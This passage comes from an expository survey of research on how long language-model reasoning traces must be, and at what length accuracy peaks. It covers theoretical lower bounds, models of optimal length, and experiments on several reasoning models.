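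This proves that such problems exist, but it doesn't give the minimum length for any familiar one. Running time can be used to calculate a minimum, but Tomlinson and colleagues explain why this is seldom useful. If a forward pass takes about *n*² operations, then a problem that needs *n*⁵ operations needs a trace of at least about *n*³ tokens. But for specific problems in P, there are almost no proofs that the running time must grow faster than *n*, and dividing *n* by *n*² gives a minimum of less than one token.

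The approach does show that no NP-hard problem has a trace of polynomial length unless P = NP. Constraint satisfaction, the general form of the house puzzles that Lin and colleagues studied, is NP-hard, so the result fits their suggestion that the number of tokens for such puzzles may grow exponentially.

### A limit on communication

Tomlinson and colleagues obtain bounds for particular problems by limiting communication inside the transformer instead of depth. They use a model called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It cuts the input at some point into a prefix and a suffix. A language model processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes within the prefix can depend on the suffix. Two kinds of information can cross the cut:

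- a summary of the prefix that is at most *a* bits long and doesn't depend on the suffix
- up to *b* individual tokens from the prefix, which attention selects in light of the suffix

The BAPO must compute the answer from these, together with the suffix and the position of the cut, and it must succeed wherever the cut falls. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length. The model places no limit on computation on either side of the cut.

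Deciding whether the number of ones is even (parity) is BAPO-easy, because one bit is enough to record whether the prefix has an even number of ones, and the rest can be worked out from the suffix. Deciding whether there are more ones than zeros (majority) is BAPO-hard, because the answer can depend on exactly how many ones the prefix contains.

The proof for majority is easiest to follow with *a* = 3, which allows eight different summaries. Among nine nine-bit prefixes, one for each number of ones from 1 to 9, at least two must share a summary. Suppose these are the prefixes with six ones and four ones. Adding a nine-bit suffix with four ones gives inputs with 10 and 8 ones out of 18, and only the first has a majority. But the summary and the suffix are the same for both inputs, so the BAPO gives both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Whichever two prefixes share a summary,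 some suffix leads to the same error.

The *b* tokens that attention selects could still reveal the difference. To prevent this, the proof adds masking tokens to the prefixes. For any attention function, one can find the positions that would get the highest scores and put the same zeros and ones there in all nine prefixes. Attention then selects only tokens that all the prefixes share. The masking tokens include as many zeros as ones, so they don't change which inputs have a majority.

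When the BAPO writes a trace, the first token is the same for both inputs because the summary, the selected tokens and the suffix are the same. This token becomes part of the suffix and may direct attention to new positions, where the proof places more masking tokens. The next token is therefore also the same, and so on until both traces end in the same answer.

For every trace token, the proof may need *b* zeros and *b* ones as masking tokens for each combination of the eight summaries and nine suffixes. With *b* = 1, that is 144 positions per trace token. If the trace grew more slowly than the input, a long enough input would have room for them all, and the BAPO would get some input wrong. A trace that always leads to the right answer must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input.

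The bound can be very low. With these values, a 1,000-bit input has room for the masking tokens of only six trace tokens, so the proof rules out traces of up to six tokens. Because *a* and *b* are properties of the abstract model that nobody has measured for a real one, the theorem is informative about the rate of growth but not about the number of tokens a given prompt needs.

Tomlinson and colleagues use the same approach for two other problems. In triplet matching, the task is to decide whether two numbers in a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of a given modulus. In graph reachability, it is to decide whether a path leads from one node of a network to another, which their plain-language summary compares to asking whether one can get from Seattle to Austin by bus. They also describe explicit procedures that show how many tokens are enough. The table gives rates of growth.

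| Problem | Tokens required | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of *n* bits | *n* | *n* log *n* |
| Triplet matching with *n* numbers | *n* | *n* |
| Reachability with *n* nodes and *m* edges | *m* | *n*² |
| Following *k* links in a list of *n* entries | no bound given | *k* |

For majority, the procedure writes a running count in binary after each bit, and each count takes about log *n* tokens. Real models have single tokens for many numbers, so they could probably avoid the extra log *n* factor. For triplet matching, the trace gives the partner each number would need, followed by a 1 or a 0 to show whether the list contains it. For reachability, the procedure repeatedly writes which nodes it has visited and which it still has to visit. It is an open question whether a trace of about *m* + *n* tokens would be enough.

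A problem can be too hard for one pass and still have a short trace. An example is the task from the first section, following links through a list. If the number of links grows with the length of the list, a BAPO can't give the answer directly, but with a trace it needs only *k* tokens to follow *k* links, however long the list is.

### The input-doubling loophole

Because a BAPO has unlimited computing power on each side of the cut, it can solve any yes/no problem by first copying the whole input into the trace, which takes *n* tokens. Wherever the cut then falls, at least one side contains a complete copy of the input and can solve the problem alone. If that side is the prefix, it needs to pass on only one bit, the answer. So *n* + 1 tokens are enough for every yes/no problem, including problems that no computer can solve.

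Tomlinson and colleagues close this loophole by requiring that a BAPO with the same summary function be able to compute the summary. This is closer to a real transformer, which applies the same layers to the prefix as to everything else. Copying the input no longer helps, because a problem too hard for the BAPO is also too hard to solve in the summary. The "enough" column of the table refers to this restricted version.

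The lower bounds hold with or without the restriction, since anything the more powerful BAPO can't do, the weaker one can't do either. But proofs of this kind apply to the unrestricted BAPO, and because of the loophole, *n* + 1 tokens are always enough for it. They therefore can't show that a yes/no problem needs a trace that grows faster than its input. The paper also leaves open whether any problem needs such a trace in the restricted version.

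### When attention selects one token

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves similar bounds for a different simplified transformer, in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads weight over all positions, although heads in trained models often put most of their weight on a few.

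Parity needs a trace of linear length in this model. Each head can look at only one bit, but which one it selects can depend on the whole input, so a head can convey information about bits it doesn't select. For example, a single head can check whether all the bits are 1 by looking for a 0, even though the answer depends on every bit. The linear length needed for parity therefore doesn't follow just from the fact that every bit matters and each head can look at only one.

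The proof therefore fixes some of the input bits so that every attention head attends to them, which leaves each internal value dependent on only a few of the remaining bits. If the trace is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in the trace, including the answer. Most of the input bits are still free, and the parity of a string isn't determined until every bit is fixed, so no trace this short can give the right answer. The same argument works for majority, because fixing a tenth of the bits can't determine which value is more common.

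Amiri and colleagues also prove that the trace must grow at least linearly with the length of the input for finding the middle digit of a product and the median of a list. Graph reachability needs about as many tokens as the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of nodes. For multiplication, the traces in earlier work used the school method, which takes about *N*² steps for *N*-digit numbers, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs about *N* log *N*.

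The three ways of modelling a transformer give quite different minimum trace lengths. The table's TC⁰ column refers to networks whose width can grow with the input. Li and colleagues show that these networks can solve every problem in TC⁰ without a reasoning trace.

| Problem | TC⁰ | BAPO | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | None | None | Linear |
| Majority | None | Linear | Linear |
| Tracking five cups | More than logarithmic, if TC⁰ differs from NC¹ | None | Linear |
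| Graph reachability | More than logarithmic, under a similar conjecture | Linear in edges | Edges × log of nodes |

Majority takes a single gate in a TC⁰ circuit, but a BAPO can't send the count across the cut. Tracking the cups is hard for TC⁰ but easy for a BAPO. Seven bits are enough to record which of the 120 arrangements the cups are in after the prefix, and a BAPO can then compute further shuffles without limit. A BAPO bound therefore doesn't measure serial depth. A real transformer has limited depth and limited communication, so it may need a long trace for either reason.

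Parity is the hardest case to interpret. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that some softmax transformers of fixed depth can compute parity in one pass if they encode positions suitably. The linear bound therefore comes from hard attention and doesn't apply to transformers in general. But Amiri and colleagues cite many experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on long inputs unless they could write out steps. They explain that changing any single bit changes the answer, which makes the right weights hard to find through training. So a trained model may need a trace for parity even though other weights would make it unnecessary.

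Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits. The full trace gave the parity after every bit. The networks still succeeded when the trace gave only every second or third parity, but not when it gave far fewer. For this task, the trace could be cut to about a third of its full length, which is consistent with a minimum length that grows linearly with the number of bits.

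### Tests on large models

Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether the traces of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also get longer as the input grows. The tasks were majority, triplet matching and reachability, with input sizes from 5 to 101. For each size they generated 500 inputs, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. They made the majority lists as hard as possible by making the number of 1s differ from the number of 0s by only one.

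Accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew when reasoning was off, or at the smallest budget for Gemini, whose reasoning can't be turned off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost always right at every effort level, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used far more tokens, about 8,000 to 9,000 for majority and triplet matching at size 101, or roughly 80 to 90 per item. It still got only about 75% of the larger majority problems right.

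Linear growth in the number of tokens a model writes doesn't prove that the minimum number required grows linearly, since a model might write more for longer inputs even when the task doesn't require it. But on three BAPO-easy tasks, the models used far fewer tokens, and the number often levelled off as the inputs grew. This makes it less likely that input length alone explains the linear growth, although the comparison covers only three tasks of each kind.

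In a second experiment, GPT-5.2 had its trained reasoning turned off and had to reason in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 and 100 words improved accuracy but left it well short of perfect for larger inputs. With 200 words, accuracy was nearly perfect even for inputs of size 101. This is much less text than the models' own reasoning used, so Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the internal traces were inefficient. The majority results were uninformative in this experiment because GPT-5.2 often skipped the counting, as the first section described.

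He and colleagues tried a language version of the cups problem on Qwen3, a family of open models. The prompt gave an object's starting orientation and a series of rotations, and the model had to name the final orientation from 60 possibilities. In principle, a trace needs only one entry per rotation, but written reasoning began to help only at about 512 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right with four rotations. With its trace limited to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy fell to 7.5% with twelve rotations. The limit doesn't explain this drop, because no model scored above 7.5% beyond eight rotations, even with a full trace.

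### Why a fixed budget eventually fails

If a problem requires a trace that grows with the input, any fixed token budget will be too small for large enough inputs. For example, if a problem needs at least half a token per item, 1,024 tokens can't be enough for more than 2,048 items, however well the model uses them.

Tomlinson and colleagues apply this argument to methods for shortening traces. Researchers usually report the average reduction on a benchmark, such as 30%. A 30% reduction can hold at every input size, because 70% of a linearly growing trace still grows linearly. But a method that shortens every trace to the same number of tokens will fail once the inputs are long enough. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of method on benchmarks of mixed questions, because the questions have no common measure of size. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore recommend testing on problems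 whose size can be varied.

A fixed budget can fail because of limited depth, as in the cups problem, where a fixed number of passes is still a shallow circuit, or because of limited communication, as in the majority problem.

The theorems don't determine the input size at which a model will start to fail. With the values from the majority proof (*a* = 3 and *b* = 1), a model with a budget of 1,024 tokens is certain to fail only on inputs of more than about 147,000 bits. GPT-5.2, limited to 100 words, already made mistakes on inputs of about a hundred items. Real models probably reach their limits much earlier because they don't follow the procedure that needs the fewest tokens.

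### A threshold for each question

All of these results concern families of problems that come in different sizes. A single competition question has no size to vary, but it could still have a minimum length. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, propose that it does and call this the token complexity hypothesis. For a given model and question *i*, there is a threshold τᵢ such that

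the answer is correct if and only if the trace has at least τᵢ tokens

whatever the style of the trace. They exclude unreasonable traces, such as a hundred tokens of blank space. Tomlinson and colleagues also use the term "token complexity", but they mean the growth of the minimum over a whole family of problems, for an ideal procedure. The threshold of Lee and colleagues belongs to one question and one model.

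They tested the hypothesis by giving five models the same questions with 31 different prompts. Some prompts limited the number of words, tokens or steps, while others asked for bullet points, Chinese, bad grammar or only numbers and equations. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions.

The length of the response affected accuracy much more than its style did. On the MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o got 81% right with an average of 586 tokens when told to think step by step. It got 79% right with 189 tokens when told to use bad grammar, and 79% with 222 tokens when told to use only numbers or equations. When told to give only the answer, it used about 10 tokens and got 42% right. For most of the 31 prompts, the results lay close to a single curve of accuracy against length, though less so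 for Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, on the harder questions.

For individual questions, the threshold was often sharp. On one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly when its response was longer than about 53 tokens and incorrectly when it was shorter, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts. Across all models and datasets, the best threshold for each question correctly separated right from wrong answers in 90% to 97% of cases. Combined across questions, the thresholds also reproduced each prompt's overall accuracy with an average error of about 6% or less.

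These figures make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. Lee and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same 31 results they used to test it. If a model always gets a question right, any threshold below the shortest response fits perfectly, and if it always gets the question wrong, an infinite threshold does. Such questions raise the average without showing that length makes any difference. This may be why the fit is best on GSM8K, the easiest set. A better test would estimate the thresholds from some of the prompts and use them to predict the results of the others.

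Even so, the thresholds roughly estimate how much a trace could shrink. On MATH-500, GPT-4o used an average of 635 tokens with the usual step-by-step prompt and 505 when asked to be concise. It would average 172 if it used only as many tokens as each question needed. The true minimum may be lower, because the 31 prompts may not have produced the shortest trace that works.

The models in this study were not reasoning models, and their responses averaged hundreds of tokens, not thousands. At those lengths, a rule under which extra tokens never lower accuracy may be a fair approximation. The rule can't hold in general, because accuracy can peak at an intermediate length and then fall (see "The trace length at which accuracy is highest").

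## The trace length at which accuracy is highest

A trace longer than the minimum length can improve accuracy, because it lets the model take smaller and easier steps. But each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so accuracy may rise with length, peak at the optimal length and then fall. Many studies report that a model's longer traces are more often wrong, which could be evidence of this fall or could have other causes.

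### Easier steps, more chances to err

In an invented example, a model works through a sum of *T* = 32 additions in *N* equal steps. However small the step, the model has a 1% chance of a slip, such as copying a number wrongly. It also has a chance of (*t*/20)² of miscalculating a step with *t* = *T*/*N* additions, which is 1% for two additions and 16% for eight. One wrong step spoils the answer, so

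accuracy = [0.99 × (1 − (*T*/20*N*)²)]^*N*

| Steps | Additions per step | Chance that a step is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 83.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 4 | 95.0% | 67% |
| 16 | 2 | 98.0% | 72% |
| 32 | 1 | 98.8% | 67% |

Going from 16 steps to 32 still makes each step more reliable, but not by enough to make up for doubling the number of steps.

Accuracy here is highest when each step does two additions, whatever the length of the sum. For a sum with 64 additions, accuracy therefore peaks at 32 steps, twice as many as before, and the peak drops to 53%.

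A better model's optimal length can be shorter or longer, depending on what has improved. If the model can handle steps twice as large (40 instead of 20), its accuracy peaks at 85% with eight steps. If it instead slips on only 0.25% of steps, its accuracy also peaks at 85%, but with 32 steps.

### A formula for the optimal length

Wu and colleagues prove a result of this kind. In their model, each step consists of a sub-question, such as "3+3", and its answer. The chance of writing the wrong sub-question is *T*/*C*, where *C* stands for the hardest task the model has been trained to handle. It grows with *T* because the right part is harder to pick out of a long sum. The chance of a wrong answer is *T*/(*NM*), where *M* is the model's capability, roughly the largest number of additions it can do in one step. Accuracy is then

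*A*(*N*) = α [(1 − *T*/*C*)(1 − *T*/(*NM*))]^*N*

where α doesn't depend on *N*. The theorem assumes that all steps are equally hard, that *T*/*C* is at most 0.9 and that no later step repairs a mistake.

To find the peak, take the logarithm of *A*(*N*) and set its derivative to zero. Writing *u* for 1/(1 − *T*/(*NM*)) turns the condition into

*u* − ln *u* = 1 − ln(1 − *T*/*C*)

The Lambert W function, which gives the *w* for which *we*^*w* equals a given number, solves equations of this form. The optimal length is

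*N*\* = *TZ* / (*M*(*Z* + 1)), with *Z* = W₋₁(−(1 − *T*/*C*)/*e*)

where W₋₁ is the lower of the function's two real branches, so *Z* is below −1. The formula implies that the optimal length rises with difficulty *T* and falls with capability *M*. The best number of additions per step also rises with *T*, because sub-questions become riskier in a longer sum and it pays to write fewer of them.

With *M* = 20 and *C* = 3,200, a sum of 32 additions has a 1% chance of a wrong sub-question, as in the invented example. The formula gives about 12 steps of 2.6 additions each. For 64 additions, it gives about 18 steps of 3.5 additions each.

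However, the peak is shallow. Without α, accuracy is 12% with 4 steps, 15% with 8, 16% with 16 and 14% with 32. Halving the size of each step halves its error rate but doubles the number of steps, so the expected number of miscalculations stays at *T*/*M* = 1.6 for any *N*. Even without slips, accuracy could not exceed *e*^−1.6, about 20%. In the invented example, halving a step cuts its error rate to a quarter, so shorter steps help much more there.

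Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to any error rate that falls towards zero along a convex curve as the number of steps grows. Accuracy still tends to zero for very long traces. But they prove only that a lower bound on the optimal length rises with difficulty and falls with capability, and the optimal length itself might not change when the bound does. The bound is also loose. With a 1% slip rate, it implies only that a step in a trace of optimal length has at most about an 86% chance of a wrong answer.

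The assumption that mistakes are final matters most for reasoning models, which often check their work. A check that catches an earlier mistake lowers the total risk of error, but Wu and colleagues treat checking as another way to divide up a task, and in the formula every additional sub-question raises that risk.

A peak in accuracy could have a cause other than errors accumulating in this way. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) derives a peak from an analogy with training, treating a chain of thought as a noisy search for a good solution, with noise inversely proportional to the chain's length. Some noise helps the search settle on a solution that generalises, so chains do worse when they are very short and have too much noise, or very long and have too little.

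### Tests of the formula

Wu and colleagues trained small networks of five to nine layers on sums with 12 to 80 additions. They controlled the trace length with a marker in the prompt that set how many additions the network did per step, from 1 to 12. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of steps. That number was higher for longer sums and lower for deeper networks, and the best number of additions per step also grew with the length of the sum, all as the formula predicts.

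The training losses also gave some support to the assumptions. Between the smallest and largest steps, the loss on sub-questions differed by a factor of about three, while the loss on their answers differed by a factor of about ten thousand. The depth of the network had almost no effect on the sub-question loss, so in this setting a more capable network could take larger steps but didn't make fewer errors in the sub-questions.

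Accuracy changed little near its peak. On problems with 24 additions, the network from the first section got 96% right with five steps, 95% with six, 94% with eight, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. The experiment clearly shows that one addition was too small a step for this network. It doesn't locate the optimum precisely, because the researchers tested only 100 sums per setting, too few to tell 94% from 96%.

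For large models, they tested the Qwen2.5 family on Level 5 questions, the hardest in the MATH dataset. To get solutions of different lengths, they prompted each model with worked examples at three levels of complexity and sampled 20 solutions per question at each level. The optimal length fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for the model with 72 billion.

This comparison used only 30 questions per model and grouped the solutions into bins five steps wide. The bins didn't all contain the same questions. If a model solves easy questions in a few lines, the bins of short solutions will contain more easy questions and show higher accuracy for that reason alone.

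Wu and colleagues measured the difficulty of 100 questions by the model's failure rate and correlated it with optimal trace length. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so difficulty accounted for about a third of the variation in optimal length. It was between 0.30 and 0.47 for larger Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models, and it was similar on science and mathematics questions from MMLU.

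Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the same 60 solutions determine both the failure rate and the optimal length. If a model solves a hard question only three times in 60, the measured optimal length depends on where those three solutions fall. A bin whose only solution is correct scores 100%, and bins with so few solutions are common at unusually long lengths. On an easy question, many bins score 100%, and if ties go to the shortest, the optimal length will be short. Hard questions could then appear to need longer traces even if length made no difference. Sampling many more solutions per question would reduce the problem.

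### State changes and the number of states

Failure rate also doesn't show what makes a question hard. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) describes tasks as finite automata to separate two kinds of difficulty, the number of states a task needs and the number of transitions it takes. A finite automaton is a fixed-memory machine that recognizes regular languages. Each time it reads a symbol, it makes a transition, either to another memory state or back to the same one. Finding the parity of 00110 takes two states, "even" and "odd", and five transitions. Tracking five cups through *n* shuffles takes 120 states and *n* transitions.

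Lee, Rush and Vafa tested 11 models on ten tasks, such as following swapped objects, finding a position on a grid and evaluating nested true/false expressions. They varied the number of states and transitions and looked for the response length at which each model was most accurate. This length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of transitions (at least 0.60 for every model) and 0.23 with the number of states (ranging from −0.88 to 0.84).

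This fits the theory of minimum length, in which a trace for the cups needs one entry per shuffle. More possible arrangements make each entry only slightly longer.

Some of the correlation with transitions may reflect how much the models write. If a model writes 200 tokens for short problems and 2,000 for long ones, the best length measured will be near 200 for the first and near 2,000 for the second, whether or not the extra tokens help. Lee, Rush and Vafa gave no instructions about length and mostly took each model's single most likely response, so the differences in length came from different problems with the same number of states and transitions. Some of these problems may have been harder than others.

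In this study, accuracy peaked at longer traces for reasoning models than for ordinary models, although Wu and colleagues found that more capable models do best with fewer steps. Both results could hold if a larger model can take bigger steps, while training in reasoning mainly helps a model avoid or repair slips. In the invented example, a lower slip rate also made the optimal trace longer.

Lee, Rush and Vafa estimated the optimal length from the numbers of states and transitions and kept only responses of about that length. This raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0% but left Llama 3.1 8B's at 55.2%.

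### Reasoning as repeated classification

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) derive an optimal trace length from the number of possible answers. They treat answering a question as picking one option out of many (classification). Under their assumptions, the chance of picking wrongly among *m* options grows in proportion to *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. A chain of thought replaces this single choice with a series of choices among a few options each, and the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step.

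If *d* = 4, the error of each choice grows with the square root of the number of options. For a question with 4,096 possible answers, the bound on the total error, in arbitrary units, is as follows.

| Steps | Options per step | Bound on the total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

In general, the best number of options per step is *e*^(*d*/2), or 7.4 here. The best number of steps is 2/*d* times the natural logarithm of the number of answers, so squaring the number of answers doubles the optimal length. Once each step has fewer than *e*^(*d*/2) options, dividing the task further makes the bound worse.

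Nadgir and colleagues tested the power law on an image classifier by merging or splitting 100 categories. The error grew roughly as *m*^0.31 when the groups were related in meaning, but hardly changed when they were random. Random groups violate the theory's assumption that similar inputs belong to the same class. They also found that Qwen3-32B was much more certain of the next token in a worked solution to a GSM8K problem than of an answer given directly. This supports the idea that a chain replaces a hard choice with easier ones, but it doesn't test which length is best. The theory's optimal length minimises an upper bound on the error, so the error itself may be lowest at a different length.

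The simplest version of the classification theory, in which only one chain leads to each answer, does not explain why parity requires written steps. Parity has two possible answers however long the string is, so there is no large set of answers to divide up, yet trained transformers fail on long strings unless they write out steps. The theory leaves out this need for serial computation, so it probably suits problems where a model has to narrow down many possibilities better than problems where it has to keep track of a running result.

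### Hard questions cause both length and error

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini on 4,428 olympiad-level problems. For each additional thousand reasoning tokens, accuracy was 3.16 percentage points lower for o1-mini, 1.96 points lower for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 points lower for o3-mini at high effort. These figures are adjusted for subject and for four tiers of difficulty.

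A pattern like this can arise even if length does no harm. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and writes 10,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. The long traces are then wrong six times as often, even if cutting or extending them would not change the model's accuracy.

Grouping the questions into four difficulty tiers removes only part of this effect, because questions within a tier still differ in difficulty, and difficulty for humans is an imperfect guide to what a model finds hard. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may reason more on problems they can't solve, or that a longer chain may be inherently more likely to end in a wrong answer.

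The paper's own comparison of effort settings is evidence that longer traces do not greatly reduce accuracy. At high effort, o3-mini used more than twice as many tokens as at medium effort on the same problems, and its accuracy was about 4 points higher. If every additional thousand tokens lowered accuracy by 2 points, accuracy should have fallen.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and was 44.4% in the longest. For two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy varied little across the groups. The groups contain different questions, so DeepSeek-R1's results don't show how writing a longer solution affects accuracy on a given question.

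### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for differences between questions. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 attempts per question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on 90 competition problems, excluding attempts that hit the token limit.

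| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest attempt was clearly the worst choice, but the shortest did not always beat a random one. On the 2025 questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition, QwQ-32B got 66.7% right with its shortest attempts and 72.3% with random ones. The pattern also disappeared on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where correct attempts were on average as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer.

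Hassid and colleagues based a method on this finding. It runs several attempts in parallel, stops the rest once three have finished, and takes a vote among those three. On the competition problems, it was more accurate than a vote among all the attempts for the same number of tokens. The method relies only on the correlation between long traces and errors, so it works whether or not long traces cause the errors.

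Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found a similar pattern in ten reasoning models. They sampled 16 traces per question and subtracted the question's average from each trace's length and correctness, leaving only differences between attempts. For most models, longer traces were more often wrong, most consistently on the harder mathematics questions. For nearly all the models, the 16 attempts used four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The differences in temperature could have affected both length and accuracy.

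On coding problems, too, failed traces were longer than successful ones, although *SEER* (2025) looked closely at only two problems. On the harder one, the median trace of a 7-billion-parameter model was 9,489 tokens when it failed and 8,296 when it succeeded. On the easier one, its traces averaged 2,037 tokens when it failed and 850 when it succeeded.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that trace length matters mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. This is partly inevitable, because accuracy has little room to vary on questions that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. On the other questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct attempts and fell on both sides. But the study measured every length relative to that average. If only one or two attempts at a question are correct, their lengths will be close to their own average,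 however long or short they are, which helps create a peak there.

### When mistakes make traces longer

Even on a single question, a mistake may lengthen the trace, because a model that goes wrong early may detect an inconsistency, go back and try again. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking and found far more of them in incorrect traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 352 of these words per incorrect trace and 95 per correct one.

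The experiments in *Re²* (2026) suggest that models recover poorly from a bad start. The model continued from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of an incorrect trace, and its accuracy dropped more when it started with more of the trace.

Feng and colleagues had a language model convert each reasoning trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the abandoned branches. The share of steps in those branches predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did. Choosing the one of 64 attempts with the lowest share raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 5 to 13 points. They present this as causal evidence, but choosing by any good predictor of wrong answers would raise accuracy, even if the predictor didn't cause them.

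Their editing experiment is a better test. They took 240 traces that ended in wrong answers, cut each off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted or replaced by a short summary.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Summary only | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
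| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, so the text of a failed attempt can mislead a model even after the model has moved on. The harm doesn't depend only on the number of tokens, since a short summary of GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch was almost as harmful as the whole branch. But these branches all came from traces that had failed, so they are more likely than most to be harmful. In a successful trace, an abandoned branch may be useful because it rules something out.

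Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed the effect of wrong turns by comparing traces that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched after reading the traces with the numbers hidden. Length and correctness had a correlation of −0.25 for Qwen3-4B without this matching, but the relation almost vanished with it. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace was 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500, and for a group of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 it was 1.9 points more accurate.

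The content of the additional tokens mattered more. Restating or elaborating on earlier steps did not affect which trace of a pair was right. In the DeepSeek group, additional checking was more common in pairs where the longer trace was right.

Matching the plans also excludes many of the traces in which a model tried one approach, dropped it and tried another. Wang and Reid show that wordiness does little harm, but they therefore provide less evidence about long searches that go wrong.

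### Setting the length from outside

Researchers can separate cause from consequence most clearly by choosing the trace length themselves, as Wu and colleagues did with the markers for their small networks. With full-sized models, they can add the word "wait" when the model tries to stop, which makes it continue. Feng and colleagues cite three studies in which doing this repeatedly raised accuracy at first but eventually lowered it. However, a model that was about to give a correct answer may treat "wait" as a sign that something is wrong, so the word itself could lower accuracy, apart from the length it adds.

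*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) instead trains copies of the same model with length penalties of different strengths and compares their average accuracy on the same problems. Neither hard questions nor unlucky attempts can explain the differences in accuracy between copies, although a penalty may change other things about the model besides the length of its traces.

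Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best copy of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens, while the copy without a penalty got 19.5% with more than 12,000. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern on four mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. But for Qwen3-1.7B, the copy without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised copy.

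Nohara and colleagues also recorded how often a copy's most common answer to a question was correct. This frequency kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell, but the copies that wrote more gave more varied answers across attempts at the same question.

For example, suppose one copy's most common answer is right on 70% of questions, and the copy gives that answer in 80% of its attempts. A second copy writes more, and its most common answer is right on 80% of questions, but it gives that answer in only 65% of its attempts. If we ignore correct answers that are not the most common, a single attempt is right 56% of the time for the first copy and 52% for the second. A vote over many attempts is right 70% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. The optimal length can therefore be longer for a user who takes a vote than for one who relies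 on a single answer.

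## How much models write on easy and hard problems

Reasoning models usually write more on harder problems. This pattern holds across broad collections of questions and for several measures of difficulty. On majority and reachability problems, GPT-5.2 used more tokens as the input grew. But models also write long traces for trivial questions, and their traces can get shorter again on very large puzzles. Researchers disagree about whether models adapt the length to each problem or have only learned how long solutions to familiar problems tend to be.

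### Token use on a calibrated benchmark

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, compared token use with difficulty on 820 new problems that need little specialist knowledge. They tested 53 configurations, nearly all of them a language model at a particular effort setting. Other language models graded the answers, and the researchers estimated the difficulty of each problem with a version of item response theory:

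ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(θ − *b*) + γ + noise

As in the simpler version from the first section, θ is ability and *b* is difficulty, but *p* is now a score between 0 and 1. The factor *a* measures how sharply the problem separates strong configurations from weak ones, and γ is the grader's leniency.

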